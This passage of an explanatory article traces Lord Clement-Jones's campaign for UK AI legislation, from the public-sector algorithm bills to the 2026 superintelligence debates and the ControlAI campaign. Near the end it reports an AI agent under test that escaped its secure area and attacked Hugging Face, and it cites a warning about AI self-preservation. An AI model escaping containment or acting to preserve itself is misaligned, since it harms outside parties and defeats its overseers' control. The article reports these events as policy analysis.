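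The Holmes bill would have made unfair rejections less likely but done little for someone who had already been unfairly rejected. The employer's AI officer would have had a duty to ensure non-discriminatory use, and accredited auditors could have examined the software. The Authority might also have identified recruitment as a gap and pressed for something to fill it. But the bill required suppliers to give labels to "customers", and the customer for recruitment software is the employer. Holmes told the Lords that anyone subject to a service involving AI would see a label, but the wording did not guarantee this. No clause gave the applicant a right to an explanation or a way to complain to the Authority. Unless ministers used their powers to add one, the applicant would have had only the same two routes.

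The problem was still unresolved when the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for a new AI law and a single regulator in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). Its chair, Alex Sobel, wanted people to know when AI played a part in decisions about them and to have ways to seek redress.

### The public authorities bill

Clement-Jones's own bill dealt with redress much more directly, but only in the public sector. He had introduced an earlier version in November 2021 (UK Parliament, *Public Authority Algorithm Bill*, 2021) and later tried to amend the Conservative government's data bill in a similar way. The longer version of 9 September 2024 (UK Parliament, *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill*) covered any system that a public authority used to "inform, recommend or make" an administrative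 decision about a service user, so it included the partly automated decisions that in 2020 he had wanted the law to cover. It exempted national security and simple calculations.

Before using a system, an authority would have to assess its impact, including any bias, and publish the result. It would also have to record on a public register that a decision involved an algorithm, and give the people affected a personal explanation of how and why it reached the decision. Staff would need the authority and competence to overrule the system. Authorities would have to keep logs for five years, showing whether the official followed the software's recommendation. They could not use systems that contracts or technical barriers prevented them from examining. People could take disputes to an independent service.

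This would not help the rejected graduate, because the employer was a private company. Even someone applying for a council job would probably not count as a "service user".

Clement-Jones based the bill on a Canadian directive already in operation. At second reading, on 13 December 2024, he cited the algorithm that estimated exam grades in 2020 and a visa-sorting tool that the Home Office abandoned after a legal challenge (Parallel Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill Debate* (2024)). Departments were supposed to publish records of their algorithms under a government standard, but he could find only nine in about two years.

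Jones replied that government policy had made the standard mandatory for departments, that data protection law covered much of the rest, and that legislation was not necessary "at this time". By February 2025, ministers had added 24 records. Clement-Jones pointed out that the standard still did not cover local authorities or police forces. Parallel Parliament records that Camrose, by then in opposition, said his party strongly agreed with the bill's aims. The Lords passed the bill on 7 February 2025, but it did not get through the Commons before the session ended in 2026.

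### Living with the Algorithm

Clement-Jones made the general case for regulation in a short book, *Living with the Algorithm: Servant or Master?* (2024), written with help from Coran Darling, a colleague at DLA Piper. The book covers disinformation, facial recognition, autonomous weapons, intellectual property and digital skills, according to Darren Grayson Chng's chapter-by-chapter *Book Review* (2025). Joanna Goodman's review in the Law Gazette also mentions biased recruitment software and automated decisions on benefits and credit. Clement-Jones feared a "hollowing out of professional skills" if AI took over the tasks on which junior staff learn, a warning quoted by Jason Sinclair (2024) in a piece also titled *Living with the Algorithm*.

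According to Chng, Clement-Jones wanted governments to assess and calibrate risk and to put guardrails around high-impact outcomes. He saw procurement rules and contract terms as useful ways to control the quality of AI in the public sector, and he gave company boards a list of questions to ask before adopting a system. He also argued that focusing on "innovation-friendly" regulation could mislead regulators. In the synopsis on Book Curl's page for *Living with the Algorithm Servant or Master*, the publisher nevertheless promises "innovation-friendly approaches to regulation". These positions are probably compatible, since Clement-Jones told Sinclair that he wanted to instil proper behaviour "without being too heavy handed about it".

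Chapter 8 compares the EU, American and British approaches and discusses international standards. The synopsis gives the aim as "international convergence". This fits Clement-Jones's speeches, in which he treated the EU and American rules more as systems for Britain to work with than as models to copy. The book also has a chapter on China. In a passage quoted by Sinclair, he distinguished between asserting British values and maintaining "a consistently hostile stance" to cooperation with China on AI safety.

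Existential risk is a minor topic in the book. In their statement of purpose in Queen Mary University of London's *Book Celebration* (2024), Clement-Jones and Darling wrote that many prominent technologists had voiced concern about existential risk. The risks Clement-Jones and Darling themselves listed were bias, damage to reputations and the loss of millions of jobs. Sinclair called the book "sober, but non-apocalyptic".

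His speeches from this period have a similar balance. In July 2023 he asked the minister whether "we need to regulate before the advent of artificial general intelligence", a suggestion he credited to other peers. In March 2024 he criticised the government for discussing existential risk and then not regulating, but most of the harms he then described came from systems already in use.

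## Superintelligence and the ControlAI campaign, 2024 to 2026

Labour won the general election of July 2024 after promising "binding regulation" on the companies that develop the most powerful AI models. The new government repeated the promise that month in the King's Speech, which sets out its planned laws. Clement-Jones had asked in March for a broader law, with common rules for everyone who builds or uses AI.

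More than two years later there was still no bill. On 21 July 2025 Clement-Jones quoted the technology secretary's warning that criminals and state-sponsored hackers were already using AI, and asked why ministers were not acting faster. The science minister, Lord Vallance, agreed that the issue was urgent but said it would be "very wrong to try to rush this", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He said that ministers would launch a consultation, and accepted that some aspects of AI "need to be looked at across AI generally".

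Ministers then became less definite about a bill. On 17 November 2025, Clement-Jones asked whether their talks with peers and industry about AI and copyright would be meaningless without legislation the following year. The minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, would not give a date for a bill and referred only to "any consultations" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, 2025). On 26 January 2026, he quoted the manifesto to her, and she promised to keep peers informed "should and when" the government consulted (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI Debate*, 2026). The King's Speech of May 2026 did not include an AI bill.

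### The speeches of January 2026

Clement-Jones raised superintelligence three times in January 2026, in the question to Lloyd and in two speeches. In a short debate on 8 January, he called for binding legislation "ahead of AGI [artificial general intelligence] or superintelligence". He thought international technical standards for risk management, testing and monitoring would be a good basis for it. He had been proposing much the same tools for ordinary AI since 2022.

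Lord Leong replied that the government preferred to regulate most AI at the point of use. Clement-Jones interrupted to ask whether this was "giving a free pass to general AI developers". Leong answered that AI had several layers, including infrastructure, data and models, and that ministers were still working out which to regulate (Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026)).

Clement-Jones gave the longer speech on 29 January, in a debate that the Labour peer Lord Hunt of Kings Heath had secured on an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. He said he was still optimistic about AI's potential but alarmed by its trajectory, particularly in defence. The major AI companies were openly trying to build superintelligence, he said, and many experts thought they could do it within five to ten years.

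He gave two examples of what current systems could already do. One was a cyber espionage campaign that the AI company Anthropic detected in September 2025, in which the attackers used AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The other was the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's warning that AI systems show "signs of self-preservation". Only Bengio's warning is about losing control of AI. The espionage campaign was dangerous for a different reason, because the AI was doing what the attackers wanted.

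Clement-Jones then raised what the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the control problem, which is how people can keep power over entities more powerful than themselves. He said nobody had a method for this. Ministers were regulating the use of AI rather than its development, which he argued "fails fundamentally when facing superintelligence". He said people would already have lost control of a system by the time it surpassed them in every domain. According to Hansard, he added that nobody could regulate "something more intelligent than the regulator just sector by sector".

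The argument about timing is the better of the two. A rule on use applies only once somebody uses a finished system, so it would come too late if people could lose control of a superintelligent system while its developer was still testing it. A rule on use that covered every sector would have the same problem. The argument therefore supports regulating development, which a cross-sector law may or may not do.

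The argument about intelligence, as he put it, is weaker. Regulators often know less than the companies they supervise, but they manage with audits, disclosure and fines. These work because companies have something to lose and employ people who can answer questions. Clement-Jones could reply that a system outside human control might not respond to any of these, but he would then be relying on the control problem again rather than on a general rule about regulating something more intelligent than the regulator.

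Clement-Jones complained that the government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, had only advisory powers, and that the promised regulation had not come. He said "It is clear what the Government should do" but did not say what that was. His Liberal Democrat colleague Lord Strasburger was more direct, calling a moratorium and binding international regulation "our only hope" (Parallel Parliament (2026)).

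### The ozone treaty and the Red Lines call

Clement-Jones thought a quick international agreement was possible because countries had reached one before, in the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. He wrongly told the Lords that "every country" had signed it within two years. The treaty had 46 signatories and took effect in January 1989. China did not join until 1991 and India until 1992, after richer countries had agreed to a fund to help with the costs. The treaty became universal only in 2009.

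The Montreal Protocol still has some value as a precedent, because the United States and the Soviet Union both signed it in 1987, so rivals did agree quickly on a shared threat. But the treaty took two decades to spread to the rest of the world, helped by funding and by trade restrictions on countries that stayed out. Chemical companies were also developing substitutes for the banned substances. Superintelligence has no obvious substitute, unless narrower AI systems can deliver most of the benefits.

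He also appears to have confused two public appeals. He said he had joined the Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025 with more than 300 prominent supporters. According to the speech, these supporters wanted to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus on how to do it safely. The Red Lines call asked governments to agree on enforceable limits for AI by the end of 2026, but its text did not specify this ban.

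The ban comes from the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published the following month. Its signatories wanted a prohibition until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" (quoted in Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Baroness Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland, described the statement separately in the same Lords debate.

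So joining the Red Lines call did not commit Clement-Jones to a ban on superintelligence. But he told the Lords that a call he had joined included such a ban, and he expressed no reservations about it, so he probably agreed with a conditional ban.

### What Clement-Jones supports

ControlAI, a non-profit group that campaigns on the risk of human extinction from AI, has been briefing UK lawmakers since November 2024 and advised peers on the January debate. Its *Campaign Statement*, only a few sentences long, begins by noting that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. It then distinguishes specialised AI, which helps science and medicine, from superintelligent systems, which "would compromise national and global security". It ends by calling on the UK to deliver on its promise of "binding regulation on the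 most powerful AI systems".

The statement therefore asks ministers to keep Labour's promise and does not mention a ban. Its listed supporters include Clement-Jones and Viscount Camrose, the former Conservative minister who rejected the Holmes bill's AI Authority in 2024 but accepted that countries would eventually need laws on the most capable systems. Someone with that view could support the statement without wanting a general AI law.

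It is not clear when Clement-Jones joined the campaign, because ControlAI lists the names without dates. According to an online analysis, *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, 125 parliamentarians had signed by 5 May 2026, 93 at Westminster and the rest in the devolved legislatures. The analysis's chart of signatures begins in January 2025.

Clement-Jones did not confirm his support for the campaign in his Lords speeches that January or June. On 29 January he said that more than 100 parliamentarians backed it, but not that he was one of them. He listed some of its proposals, including a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence, licences for advanced AI, and a requirement to demonstrate safety before deployment. He spoke again on 4 June without mentioning the campaign, though the Labour peer Lord Watson said in the same debate that he himself had joined it. The evidence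 for Clement-Jones's support is therefore ControlAI's own list, which is fairly good evidence because he speaks on AI so often that he would probably have noticed a mistake.

ControlAI goes much further than the statement and calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligent AI. Its founder repeated the demand in *Time* in September 2026 (Miotti (2026), *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*). The group also drafted a private member's bill, according to Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill on 8 September. It would prohibit anyone from developing, deploying or operating artificial superintelligence.

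Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, supporting Sobel's bill and asking him to pursue an international agreement. The government said the bill was not the right approach. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, names some of the signatories, and Clement-Jones is not among those named. Supporting the earlier statement would not have committed him to signing the letter or backing the bill.

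### Replies to the case for legislation

Baroness Lloyd answered the January debate without mentioning a moratorium. She said that existing regulators were best placed to understand the risks in their sectors, and that the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models and companies had strengthened their safeguards as a result. She also said that "most" AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, a qualifier ministers used repeatedly in 2025 and 2026. It leaves room to treat the most powerful systems, which Clement-Jones was asking about, differently, but Lloyd did not explain how.

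Other peers thought a moratorium would fail. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbencher, considered it unenforceable and suggested that ministers consult on making companies open their models to safety tests. He was happy to leave narrow AI, such as medical software, to existing regulators. Lord Markham, a Conservative, feared that North Korea or al-Qaeda would continue in secret if Britain stopped. He argued that superintelligence would be easier to hide than a nuclear programme because it needed far fewer resources. This is a serious objection to a halt by Britain alone, but a weaker one to Clement-Jones's demand for binding rules, which need not stop development altogether.

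The debate on 4 June was about a cross-sector AI bill, which Holmes was still seeking. Clement-Jones, who did not mention superintelligence in his speech, said the manifesto promise had been "abandoned without explanation". He cited the Ada Lovelace Institute's finding that 89% of the public supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers, though he did not directly ask for one. He also worried that under ministers' plans for sandboxes, a successful trial could lead to the permanent removal of legal protections.

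He ended by asking why ministers, with "the mandate and their own manifesto", did not bring forward a cross-sector framework. Labour had promised only to regulate the companies developing the most powerful models, and ministers had not done that either.

Lord Harper, a Conservative former minister, opposed a single AI regulator. He wanted existing regulators to apply a set of principles and balance them against their duties on growth. But he also supported "a relatively short piece of legislation" to make them do so, which would have created a legal duty similar to the one Camrose had postponed in 2024. Harper therefore disagreed with Clement-Jones mainly about how much to put into law. His proposal would do little about superintelligence, because the developer of a general-purpose system does not fall within any one regulator's remit.

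Lord Young of Acton, also a Conservative, opposed more regulation in principle because he thought it would favour large companies that could afford compliance departments and put Britain at a disadvantage. He preferred rules agreed with the United States, perhaps as part of trade deals. Young pointed out that Anthropic had voluntarily submitted its Mythos model to the AI Security Institute, which he took as evidence that companies had a commercial incentive to be safe. Watson had drawn the opposite conclusion from Mythos. Anthropic had withheld it from the public because of its dangerous capabilities, but a less careful company might not.

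Lloyd defended the government's approach, saying that regulators understood their own markets and that consistency was not always the first priority. Holmes asked what happened in a field with no competent regulator. Lloyd did not answer that question, but replied that the regulator "for whichever market" was well placed to decide (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

### New ministers, July to December 2026

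Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and broke up the technology department. On 20 July he promoted Kanishka Narayan, a junior AI minister, to a post with a seat at cabinet meetings. The policy on legislation changed little. On 28 September, in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Foreign Office minister Lord Wood repeated that existing regulators would regulate most AI at the point of use.

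By then the Joint Committee on Human Rights had called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator in its report of 14 September. The committee was mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and redress rather than superintelligence. But it also criticised the law for failing to target the companies that create AI systems, which could pass liability on to the less powerful organisations that used them (Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026)). This was another argument for regulating developers, and it did not depend on forecasts about superintelligence. The government had two months to respond and had not done so by 17 November.

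At Labour's autumn conference, Narayan gave a more surprising reason for not legislating. He suggested that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it and copyright law made it illegal to train the most advanced language models. He would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers of the law firm CMS thought he was "overstating the position". As Breese (2026) explains in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, copyright owners' right to sue a developer who uses their work without permission is different from a ban. A shortage of data centres in Britain also would not stop systems being built in America or China. If Narayan was right about the resources needed, Markham was probably wrong that superintelligence would be easy to build in secret.

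An incident disclosed in July 2026 made Clement-Jones's argument about timing look stronger. OpenAI said that an AI agent it was testing had escaped from a secure area and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agent was reportedly outside for a week before OpenAI realised (Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*). Rules on how customers use AI would not have prevented the attack, because it happened during testing.

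On 18 November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported that Britain lacked a legal right of access to the most advanced AI models, controls on their training and internal use, and a power to stop dangerous activity (*Guardrails for growth*, 2026). Like Clement-Jones in January, the MPs were looking at what companies do before they release a system.

The AI Security Institute wrote to Burnham on 29 November that companies were "now using AI to build their next models", and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. Its leaders were highly uncertain how far this would go, but believed AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. They had "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (quoted in Self (2026), *Burnham*). The next day Burnham told MPs that organisations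 had reported more AI-assisted cyber-attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined (Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). In 2018 the Lords committee had seen little to no progress towards general AI and described the threat of superintelligence as remote, but by late 2026 the government's experts were warning about systems that might build their successors without human involvement.

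Burnham accepted much of this warning. He told the MPs that people must always keep control over AI, and proposed international agreement on human control, openness about risks, independent checks, and keeping AI out of the hands of "bad actors". He wanted a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies, and set up a cabinet committee on AI with himself as chair. He also asked companies to be transparent and offered them the AI Security Institute's help with testing. However, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) contains no plan for an AI bill, and Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported on 2 December that international agreement would come before dedicated legislation at home.
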